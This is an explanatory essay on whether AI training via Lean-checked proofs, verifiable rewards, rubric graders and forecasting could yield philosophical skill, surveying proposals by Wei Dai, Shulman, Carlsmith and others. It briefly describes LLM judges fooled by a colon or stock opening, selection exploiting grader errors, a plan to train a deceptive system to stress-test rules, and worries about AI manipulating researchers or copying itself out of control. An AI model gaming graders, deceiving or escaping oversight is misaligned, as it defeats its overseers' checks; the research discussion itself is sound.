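Both companies also wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps and definitions by fixed logical rules. Aaronson considers this a much stricter standard than journals normally apply. Checking proofs this way also saves experts a great deal of time. As recently as February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that research-level proofs were hard to verify without expert review. Experts took months to verify Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete Lean version in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

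Someone still has to check that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove. If a programmer accidentally defined "voting system" so that nothing met the definition, Lean would accept a proof that every voting system is fair, since there would be no exceptions. Smaller mismatches do occur. OpenAI disproved a well-known hypothesis about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, but its Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper does, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends extra tests when an AI system wrote the code. It said in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October release.

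For many theorems, a mathematician can compare the two statements fairly quickly. One of the October results rules out certain values for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Leech and colleagues point out that its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for cheating. The proof is 199 pages long, but readers can rely on the computer to check it.

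### Rewarding what passes

Automatic checks are also useful for training. Developers who train a model with verifiable rewards repeat three steps many times:

1. **Attempt.** The model writes several solutions to the same problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. **Check.** A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each proof through Lean. A solution gets 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
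3. **Reinforce.** The training program adjusts the model so that solutions like the successful ones become more likely and solutions like the failed ones become less likely.

One common method compares each attempt's score with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below, so each success has three times as much influence as each failure. If all eight fail, they all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time.

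Mathematics suits this method because the problems are clear and plentiful at every level of difficulty, and the answer is often a single number that a program can check almost instantly. But checking only the answer can reward bad reasoning. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Lean would reject that step, so developers can use Lean to reward the reasoning as well as the result.

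Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the AI industry's enormous investment in the idea that automating proofs is key to a more general ability to reason. If that idea is right, philosophy should benefit.

### Proof and counterexample in philosophy

Mathematicians and philosophers both work without experiments. They propose general claims, look for counterexamples and revise the claims that fail. OpenAI's model dealt with 78 of its 372 problems by finding a counterexample. The two fields also share particular techniques. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP end with a diagonalisation, a method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. The paradox of the village barber works in the same way. The barber shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves, so he would have to differ from every villager, himself included, in whether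 he shaves that villager.

Some philosophical questions are questions of logic. Weinberg's examples include whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, and whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgement. He adds that most solutions philosophers offer depend on assumptions, stated or not, and he expects AI systems to be good at working out what follows from what. Philosophers already prove theorems in decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of choice and of rational belief). David Lewis, for example, proved theorems about the probability of conditionals.

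Strohmaier considers these two fields, together with metaphysics that starts from explicit axioms, among the most promising for AI. Because philosophical questions depend so much on one another, he expects large-scale work to be productive. AI systems could translate thousands of published theories into formal language and use other software to search for counterexamples. This would take only modest ingenuity, and spending more on computing would let the systems check more combinations. Where no definite answer is available, he thinks they could still map which sets of views fit together.

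Computers have already found a mistake in a famous philosophical argument. Kurt Gödel, who thought that we have something like a perception of sets, also wrote a short proof that God exists. It uses the notion of a "positive" property, which he did not define precisely, and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo began to check the argument with automatic theorem provers. In a version by the logician Dana Scott, the premises are roughly these:

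1. For any property, either having it or lacking it is positive, but not both.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Existing necessarily is positive.

The first two premises imply that any positive property could belong to something. If nothing could have a given positive property, that property would trivially imply every property, including its own absence. Its absence would then be positive too, which premise 1 rules out. So, by premise 3, there could be a God-like being. Such a being would have every positive property, including necessary existence. In the usual logic of possibility, if something could exist necessarily, it does exist necessarily.

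The programs confirmed that the conclusion follows from Scott's premises and that these premises are consistent. But they derived a contradiction from the premises in Gödel's own manuscript. Gödel defined a thing's "essence" as a property that implies all the thing's other properties, and left out the requirement that the thing have the essence. Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from itself trivially implies every property and counts as an essence of everything. On Gödel's definition, a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences necessarily belongs to something. Nothing can have this essence, so nothing could exist necessarily. But Gödel's premises also imply that necessary existence is positive and that any positive property could belong to something. Scott had added the missing requirement decades earlier, but apparently nobody had noticed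 that the argument was inconsistent without it.

### A valid proof with doubtful premises

The corrected proof is as valid as any proof in Lean, but it has not settled whether God exists. A theorem prover checks that the conclusion follows from the premises and can check whether the premises are consistent, but not whether they are true. Premise 1, for example, implies that either being exactly six feet tall or not being exactly six feet tall is positive, and many people would say that neither is.

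The premises also imply that nothing could ever have been otherwise, which few people believe. Suppose it is raining today. A God-like being then has the property of existing while it rains. The proof shows that being God-like is this being's essence, so being God-like implies all the being's properties, including that one. Since there must be a God-like being, it must be raining. The same reasoning applies to any truth. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel noticed this in 1987, and researchers confirmed it with theorem provers. Other philosophers have changed the premises to avoid the problem, but then we have to ask whether the new premises are true.

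Someone who finds the consequence absurd can treat the proof as an argument against one of its premises, and Lean would accept that argument too. A model rewarded for valid proofs would get the same reward for proving that God exists from these premises as for proving that God doesn't exist from different ones.

Formal definitions raise a further problem, because a proof may answer a slightly different question from the one people asked. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow discusses a similar gap in P versus NP, the problem to which VP versus VNP is an algebraic counterpart. The informal question is whether there is a fast way to do things like finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The official statement counts a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the input size *n*,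 which includes methods that take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps and are useless in practice.

The theorem about permanents likewise may not show, by itself, that permanents are hard to calculate for any grid that people will use, although nobody knows a fast method. If we take the unspecified constant *c* to be 1, the minimum for a grid with 1,000 rows is about 2.9 million steps. A determinant takes roughly *n*³ steps, which is a billion for a grid that size. With the same constant, the bound exceeds *n*³ only when the grid has more than 134 million rows.

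Computer scientists can accept this definition because they can also time their programs. Philosophers who define justice or knowledge formally can only test the definition against their judgements about cases. In most philosophy, finding premises or definitions worth reasoning from is a large part of the work, and automatic checks don't reward it directly.

### Testing whether mathematics transfers

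Mathematical training could still improve philosophical judgement indirectly, for instance by teaching a model to look for its own mistakes. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues compared more than 20 models that did well in mathematics and found that most had not improved in other areas. The method of training seemed to matter most, so the researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version imitated a stronger model's worked solutions. The other had to find its own solutions and received a reward when the answer was right. These are their average scores, in per cent, on four tests of each kind:

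| Kind of test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other language tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives 60.0 for other reasoning after rewards, but the four scores it lists average 51.0. With either figure, rewards for mathematics alone improved the model in other areas, while imitation made it much worse at ordinary language tasks. The researchers also found that rewards mostly changed how likely the model was to use logical words such as "But" and "So", while imitation also affected many words unrelated to the task.

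This is good evidence for some transfer, though the averages probably exaggerate it. The score on the planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4, and without that test the average for other reasoning rose only from 36.6 to 46.2. The starting model also lacked the usual training in how to respond to users, so it may have failed some questions just because it didn't answer in the expected form. The score for following instructions, already high, barely changed (69.2 to 70.0).

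None of the tests involved philosophy, and all had answers that the researchers could mark right or wrong. This may be why the results look better than those of Cooper and colleagues, who found that extra "thinking" made little difference when models judged philosophical arguments. Training on mathematics may help a model reach definite answers in other subjects without making it better at judging whether a premise is plausible.

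Developers can also try to reward good answers that no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues gave each medical question a checklist, with items such as whether the answer told the patient to seek urgent care. A second model decided which items an answer satisfied, which determined the reward. This improved performance on a medical test by up to about 30% compared with training on a single overall mark from the second model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Zenan Huang and colleagues used a similar method with about 5,000 examples and reported a 5.2% improvement on open-ended tasks, especially in the humanities.

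However, these rewards are reliable only if the marker is. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, found that models used as markers often accepted an "answer" consisting only of a colon or of an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Developers can correct an error that obvious, but subtler ones are harder to catch. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was too lenient about counterexamples to definitions, so a model trained with it as the marker could earn high rewards for counterexamples as poor as the farm two miles from its neighbour. Writing a checklist also requires knowing what a good answer contains. Doctors largely agree about when chest pain is urgent, but a checklist for an essay on free will might include "answers the strongest objection", and philosophers disagree about which objection that is.

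### Answers that arrive late

Forecasting lies between mathematics and philosophy. Nobody can look up whether a government will fall next year, and forecasters have to weigh different kinds of evidence without a formula. But by the end of that year, the government has either fallen or survived. Developers can then score the forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the government an 80% chance of falling gets 0.04 if it falls and 0.64 if it survives.

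The score rewards honesty about uncertainty. Suppose the evidence makes an event 70% likely. Saying 70% gives an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is the best possible. Saying 100% would give 0.30, and saying 50% would give 0.25.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used the outcomes of events to train a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They could use events that had already happened but that the model had not read about, so they didn't have to wait for the outcomes. The trained model had a Brier score of 0.193, about as good as that of o1, a much larger OpenAI model. Its probabilities were also better calibrated than o1's, meaning they came closer to how often the events happened.

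So rewards can improve judgement even when the feedback is noisy. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was reasonable, since unlikely things happen, but much of the luck averages out over thousands of outcomes. Some of what the model learns may be useful in philosophy, where people are often too confident in their favourite theories. Forecasting would also be a better test of transfer than most of the tests Huan and colleagues used. If a model trained only on mathematics became better at predicting elections, it would have improved at weighing inconclusive evidence.

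There is no obvious way to turn philosophical questions into forecasts. A model could predict whether more than 55% of philosophers will say in 2030 that the mind is physical, and a survey could check the prediction, but this would train the model to predict philosophers' opinions. If most philosophers were wrong about the mind, even the most accurate forecaster would learn nothing from its rewards about their mistake. Forecasts can be more useful when a philosophical position depends partly on facts, such as whether a policy defended for its effects will have them.

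### Solutions and understanding

Some mathematicians think that even in mathematics, rewards for solving problems are aimed at the wrong goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, argue that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until ordinary students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists worry that as companies produce solutions faster and faster, there will be no time for this process.

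The October papers support part of their complaint. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Weinberg quotes, found them "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", though she thought there was a lot to learn from them. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. Mathematicians already accept some results whose proofs are too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups. He expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

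Even if he is too optimistic, mathematicians can use a theorem verified in Lean before anyone understands why it is true. Philosophers can't do the same with most of their conclusions. Suppose a model produced an argument that people have free will, but the argument was too difficult for anyone to follow. Lean could at most confirm that the conclusion followed from the premises, so people would still have to understand the premises to decide whether to believe it. Many of them would also have asked the question to learn what makes a choice free, and they couldn't learn that from a simple "yes".

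## Plans for AI systems that do philosophy well

The proof assistant Lean can check a proof because logicians worked out exactly what a proof is. Nobody has done the same for philosophical arguments in general, so Wei Dai thinks AI systems may improve much faster at science and mathematics than at philosophy. He and others have proposed ways to close this gap, and their proposals depend on different assumptions about what philosophical skill is.

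### Solomonoff's ideal learner

Wei Dai's main example of a well-understood method is Solomonoff induction, an ideal of learning from evidence that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It represents everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s, and treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the string continues. A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−*n*), so simpler hypotheses count for more. The method discards any program that gets a digit wrong. To predict the next digit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

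Suppose the string so far is 010101 and only two programs match it. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 32/33, or about 97%.

This is a good way to learn because, if a program of *n* bits generates the observations, the learner makes at most *n* wrong predictions, however long it goes on. If programs are written in a suitable code, their weights sum to at most 1 at the start. Each time the learner predicts the wrong digit, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated. The true program is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below 2^(−*n*), as it would after more than *n* mistakes.

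No computer can carry this out in full, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever print another digit. But it is still a fairly precise account of what scientists are trying to do. Mathematicians have axiomatic set theory, a short list of axioms from which they can derive nearly all their theorems. Wei Dai accepts that both accounts are imperfect, but sees nothing remotely like them for philosophy.

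Wei Dai's view is exceptionalism about method, though he doesn't say that philosophers use a special faculty. He thinks people have some general way of making slow progress on confusing questions that they can't yet explain. In a 2023 comment quoted in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), he writes that the methods people use in science and in philosophy don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both.

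But science progressed for centuries before Solomonoff, so scientists can't have needed his account. The argument about wrong predictions suggests that they needed observations that eliminate false hypotheses, which are also why the ideal learner succeeds. Philosophers have few such observations, and perhaps philosophy lacks a formal account partly because it lacks this feedback. Mathematics supports Wei Dai better, since there the formal account came first and made automatic checking possible.

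### Whether it matters that philosophy is a science

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, works out what would follow if Williamson were right that philosophy is a science much like the others. AI systems that could use the methods of the other sciences could then use most of the methods of philosophy. Williamson also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people rather than mainly through rare geniuses. If so, many copies of a system could work on different parts of a problem at once. The post's author still thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right, but is not confident.

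A reader of an earlier version objected that calling philosophy a science settles nothing. The reader replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in the list of Williamson's claims and found that nearly all still sounded acceptable. On this view, the important question is whether the process that makes AI systems good at science would also make them good at philosophy. A system that decides that 2 + 2 = 5 or that quantum mechanics is false will soon fail at practical tasks, but one that adopts a terrible moral creed may never fail at them as a result.

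This objection is right about the label, but Williamson also argues in detail that philosophers and scientists share particular methods, such as choosing the theory that best explains the evidence. A system that learned those methods in science would have them available for philosophy, but it might use them badly there without anyone noticing. A reply to the 2026 post says that philosophy stands out for how easily people get stuck in wrong answers, because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and people get no feedback from reality.

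### Waiting for competence by default

The simplest plan is to keep building more capable systems and let philosophical competence come with them. Bentham's Bulldog supports this plan by listing things people know but can't check. People know, for example, that stars still exist after moving beyond the observable universe, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Philosophers also know that some theories are wrong, such as average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average well-being. Evolution gave us such knowledge only as a by-product, but developers want their systems to think clearly about important subjects, so developers should be able to do at least as well.

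A reader commenting on Forethought's website answers that we know about the distant stars through physics. Well-tested theories imply that the edge of the observable universe is only the limit from which light has had time to reach us. The example therefore shows that people can extend a tested theory, not that they can do without one. Average utilitarianism is a better example. It implies that if everyone were being tortured, we could improve the world by creating more people and torturing them slightly less. Nearly everyone can see that this is wrong without an experiment.

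But evolution also produced philosophers who disagree about most of the big questions. If AI systems develop in a similar way, we should expect them to recognize the flaws in average utilitarianism but disagree about which moral view is right. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the least we can expect is something like this, with systems that are sharper than the best human philosophers but don't converge. In the essay, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build systems that find the right answers to important moral questions.

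Abilities can also develop unevenly. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Wei Dai points out that image generators of the time drew many things well but often gave people four or six fingers. He feared that later systems might be similarly bad at philosophy while excelling at science. The fact that image generators have since become much better at hands is encouraging, but anyone can count fingers, so developers knew about the problem and could tell when they had fixed it.

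### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a more active plan. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, trying to ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, and developers modify the systems to get better grades. Once a system is somewhat better than the philosophers, it grades the next generation, which grades the one after that.

The plan works only if a grader can recognise philosophy better than it could write itself. People often can, and many philosophers who could never have written Derek Parfit's books on ethics can tell how good they are. But a commenter on Forethought's site thinks it is far from obvious that this ability is general, and a grader that misses a decisive objection to an argument will overrate the argument.

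Selection makes such errors worse. Suppose a grader's score is an essay's quality plus some error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. If developers generate a thousand essays and keep the one with the highest score, on average half of its lead in score over the typical essay is error. More attempts will find better essays, but also essays that benefit more from the grader's weaknesses. If the next grader learns from the winning essays, it may inherit those weaknesses. Wei Dai makes the general point in a comment on Carlsmith's essay that human evaluations don't seem safe when something much more capable than a human is optimising for them.

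Good reasoning might also support more than one conclusion. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian could be equally skilled, in which case rewarding skill would favour neither. Bentham's Bulldog replies that anyone competent enough at biology can see that evolution happened, and that enough competence in ethics might likewise reveal which theory is true. But biologists had evidence from fossils and the distribution of species, and it isn't clear what the equivalent evidence would be in ethics.

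Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders and trusting the results they agree on, but this would help only if the systems had not all learned from the same professors.

### Selecting rules that work elsewhere

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the researcher Carl Shulman proposes to find out which rules of reasoning work and then apply them where nobody can check the answer. Developers can already write rules in ordinary language and have one AI model judge whether another has followed them. Shulman would use this to compare ways of thinking:

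1. Write several sets of rules for reasoning.
2. Have AI systems follow each set on questions with known answers.
3. Keep the set that gives the best results, preferring short sets.
4. Train a system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
5. Apply the surviving rules to questions without known answers.

One rule might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured your political opponents. Another might be to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Science offers some evidence that rules like these can matter a great deal. Shulman says only about half of the studies in prestigious journals may hold up when other researchers repeat them. When journals accept a study based on its plan, before the results are known, the findings hold up about as often as they should.

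Short rules matter because a long enough set could contain the answers. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and a useless set of rules amounts to guessing. The chance that it gets everything right is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. There are 2⁵⁰ sets of rules that are 50 bits long, so even if all of them were useless, the chance that any would get a perfect score is less than one in a quadrillion. With 100 bits, one set could just list the answers. A page of English contains thousands of bits, so developers would need thousands of questions to test a page of rules this way.

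This reasoning supports trusting the rules on more questions of the same kind, but philosophical questions may be of a different kind, as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges. For example, success in science might depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics might depend on starting from the right intuitions. Shulman would therefore also test the rules on questions that were once very hard, such as whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1900 could anticipate quantum mechanics. Success would be impressive, but experiments confirmed quantum mechanics, so this question may also differ in kind from philosophical ones.

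When asked which philosophical disputes his plan might resolve, Shulman gave past examples because any current one would offend somebody. He mentioned the divine right of kings and the argument that women should be barred from certain professions because they don't want to enter them. Better reasoning would have exposed the flaws in both, since people had used bad logic or false claims about the world to support a moral conclusion. The plan should work best in such cases.

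### Newcomb's problem

A harder test is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An open box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. Yesterday, someone who is extremely good at predicting such choices put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if she expected you to take only that box.

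| Your choice | She expected you to take one | She expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

"One-boxers" note that people who take one box usually leave rich. If the predictor is right 99% of the time for either choice, people who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while those who take both average 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxers average more whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

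"Two-boxers" reply that the money is either already in the box or it isn't. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, as each column of the table shows.

Shulman's plan could clear up a lot here, because good rules would expose anyone who got the averages wrong or thought two-boxers had overlooked them. One participant in the LessWrong discussion was surprised to meet a two-boxer who admitted that one-boxers end up with more money. Another replied that this is practically part of the problem's description, so two-boxers must already know it. Some two-boxers think a choice is free only to the extent that nobody could have predicted it perfectly, and they use whatever freedom they have to take the extra $1,000.

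Good rules would also separate Newcomb's problem from a question on which both sides can agree: whether to bind yourself to taking only one box, if you can do so before the predictor decides. Even a two-boxer should do it, because binding yourself then causes the predictor to put in the million. A developer who wants to know how to build an AI system that others will try to predict may therefore get an answer without settling the original dispute.

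Running Newcomb's problem with real money would not settle whether to take one box or two, because the two sides already agree about what would happen. Researchers would still have to decide how to score the results, which is the same philosophical question they were trying to settle. One-boxing wins if they compare the average winnings of people who choose each option, while two-boxing wins if they ask whether each person could have got more from the same two boxes.

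The plan might even produce a confident answer for a poor reason. Medical researchers have learned to assign drugs at random, because patients who choose a drug may differ in other ways from patients who don't. A set of rules that did well in medicine would very likely include random assignment. Suppose the predictor fills the boxes, and then a coin toss decides whether each person takes one or both. Those assigned both boxes will average $1,000 more, so by this rule two-boxing appears to be the better choice. A one-boxer will object that the coin breaks the connection between choice and prediction that made the problem interesting. The rule's success in medicine doesn't show whether she is right, because medical researchers want to break connections like this one.

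A commenter on Forethought's site suggests that people adjust for such differences through careful thought and ask whether the rules are plausible in themselves. That is sensible, but people would then be using their own philosophical judgement to decide which rules to trust. Shulman says only that his method would probably be much better than how people approach these questions now. He is probably right about disputes in which bad statistics or wishful thinking play a large part.

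### Understanding philosophy first

Wei Dai would like people to understand how philosophy works before they rely on machines to do it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he describes philosophy as what we do with confusing questions for which we have no established method. He has distinguished two ways to build a system that can deal with such questions. Developers could have the system consult or imitate human philosophers without knowing why the philosophers' thinking works, or they could understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm. More modest goals include finding an explicit method for some philosophical problems or working out what such problems have in common.

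If the ambitious version succeeded, developers could check a system's reasoning directly, as Lean checks proofs. But "What is the right method for philosophy?" is itself a confusing question with no established method for answering it. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai recalls moving from science to the philosophy of science at 15, then to probability, decision theory and, at about 35, metaphilosophy. Ten years later he was making little progress alone and could find almost nobody else working on it. One acquaintance in AI safety had an unpublished idea and was fairly sure it would work, but was too busy to discuss it.

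A commenter on that post thinks people reason badly about abstract matters without regular contact with reality, and expects to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking in isolation. When Wei Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, the commenter said it had helped him make practical decisions and understand his own values. Such experience could well improve someone's judgement about how to treat people, but it is harder to see how it could help them decide whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

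The commenter suspects that philosophy has no single correct method, and compares it to training neural networks, where some procedures work better than others but none is correct for every problem. If so, a partial understanding of philosophical method would still help, but developers could not wait for a complete one. In a 2026 interview, Forethought asks Wei Dai whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with questions about the long-run future, and whether those systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

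### Pensatura

Two former academic philosophers, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, are trying to build a system for philosophy without first settling what philosophy is. In a 2023 article, they argued that AI could affect the field as much as the invention of writing did, but they were thinking of tools that assist human philosophers. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a prototype called Pensatura that is meant to do much of the philosophical work itself.

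Pensatura divides a question among many AI tasks, which look for sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It then stores the results for later use. Each stored argument lists its premises and makes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Gettier's argument, for example, might go in like this:

- **Premises:** Smith has a justified true belief about the coins. Smith doesn't know.
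- **Conclusion:** Knowledge is not just justified true belief.
- **Support:** The conclusion follows logically from the premises.

Once someone has put an argument into formal language, Lean can check whether its premises support its conclusion. A record of the system's arguments should also show which premises each conclusion relies on, so that readers can find every affected conclusion if later inquiry undermines a premise. Philosophers rarely keep track of this even in their own work, so a reliable record could be valuable even to people who distrust the system's judgement.

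The prototype also includes tools for assigning probabilities, where small differences matter a lot. If a conclusion depends on ten independent premises, each 95% likely, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 90% each it is 35%, and at 80% it is 11%. Without the feedback forecasters get, it is hard to tell whether a premise about knowledge or obligation should have been given 80% instead of 90%, so the final probability may mean very little even if the argument is carefully built.

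Clay wants the system to inform decisions such as how much authority an AI laboratory should give a research system that helped design its own tests. Pensatura already processes about two billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and he expects that to rise to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. He also asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success, which is probably the hardest part. Justin Weinberg, who published the article on Daily Nous, is ambivalent. He doubts that philosophy is mainly about producing answers, and worries about what such technology might replace.

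### Being able and being disposed

Even a system that can do excellent philosophy might not do it when it matters. In a January 2026 essay, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself in the essay, says he wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", meaning the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to do this eventually, so he worries mainly about whether they will be disposed to do it.

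He thinks this matters because AI systems will have to apply human concepts in situations that no human has faced. His main example is manipulation. Lying to someone or brainwashing her is clearly wrong, but people are unsure about cases such as emotional rhetoric. An AI system that could predict exactly how a person would react to each possible sentence would face such doubtful cases all the time. It often couldn't just ask her what she considers manipulative, because the situation might be too complicated to explain, or her answer might depend on how the question was worded. It would then have to decide which wording was fair, which is part of what it needed to ask her.

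A very capable system would presumably know what people would say about such a case after long reflection, but it might not act accordingly. The ladder of graders and Shulman's plan mostly address capability, since a system that gets high marks for an essay on manipulation could still manipulate people. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to collect examples of good philosophical reasoning from practical decisions as well as from academic papers. He also suggests letting systems reflect on their own values in a contained setting to see what they conclude, and developing tools for inspecting how they reason.

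Carlsmith calls this philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because he thinks some questions may have no objectively correct answer. Our existing moral views on using pigs in medical experiments, for example, could develop in more than one direction, and we may prefer one of them simply because it is ours. Teaching a system to do this kind of philosophy might then be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. This reason to expect trouble differs from Wei Dai's. Skill in science might not carry over to philosophy even if developers understood philosophical method perfectly, because a system could reason flawlessly from values that nobody shares.

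He doesn't think everything depends on getting philosophy right. People constantly make philosophical mistakes, for instance about whether some remark was dishonest, and manage anyway. A system also doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill people or copy itself out of its developers' control. He would first build systems that reliably avoid such things, then use their help with harder questions. Manipulation is an exception, because the systems meant to help could already be manipulating the researchers.

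In his comment on Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai doubts that the available tools are good enough. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and a system might seem philosophically competent while lacking something important. He fears that people could discover this only after AI systems had surpassed them in most other areas, when it would be too late to stop. Another commenter warns against including reflective equilibrium in the definition of human-like philosophy, since some philosophers reject that method.

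Wei Dai also asks whose philosophy the systems should learn. People disagree so much that many of them must be wrong, and he finds it unacceptable either to impose one tradition on everyone or to reproduce every tradition, mistakes included. Carlsmith regards this as a version of the familiar problem of deciding whose wishes an AI system should follow. The problem would arise even in a short conversation about medical treatment. One patient may think a moving story about a fellow patient is a normal way to persuade her, while another thinks it bypasses her judgement. If they still disagreed after long reflection, no assistant could treat them identically and do philosophy in a way they both endorsed.
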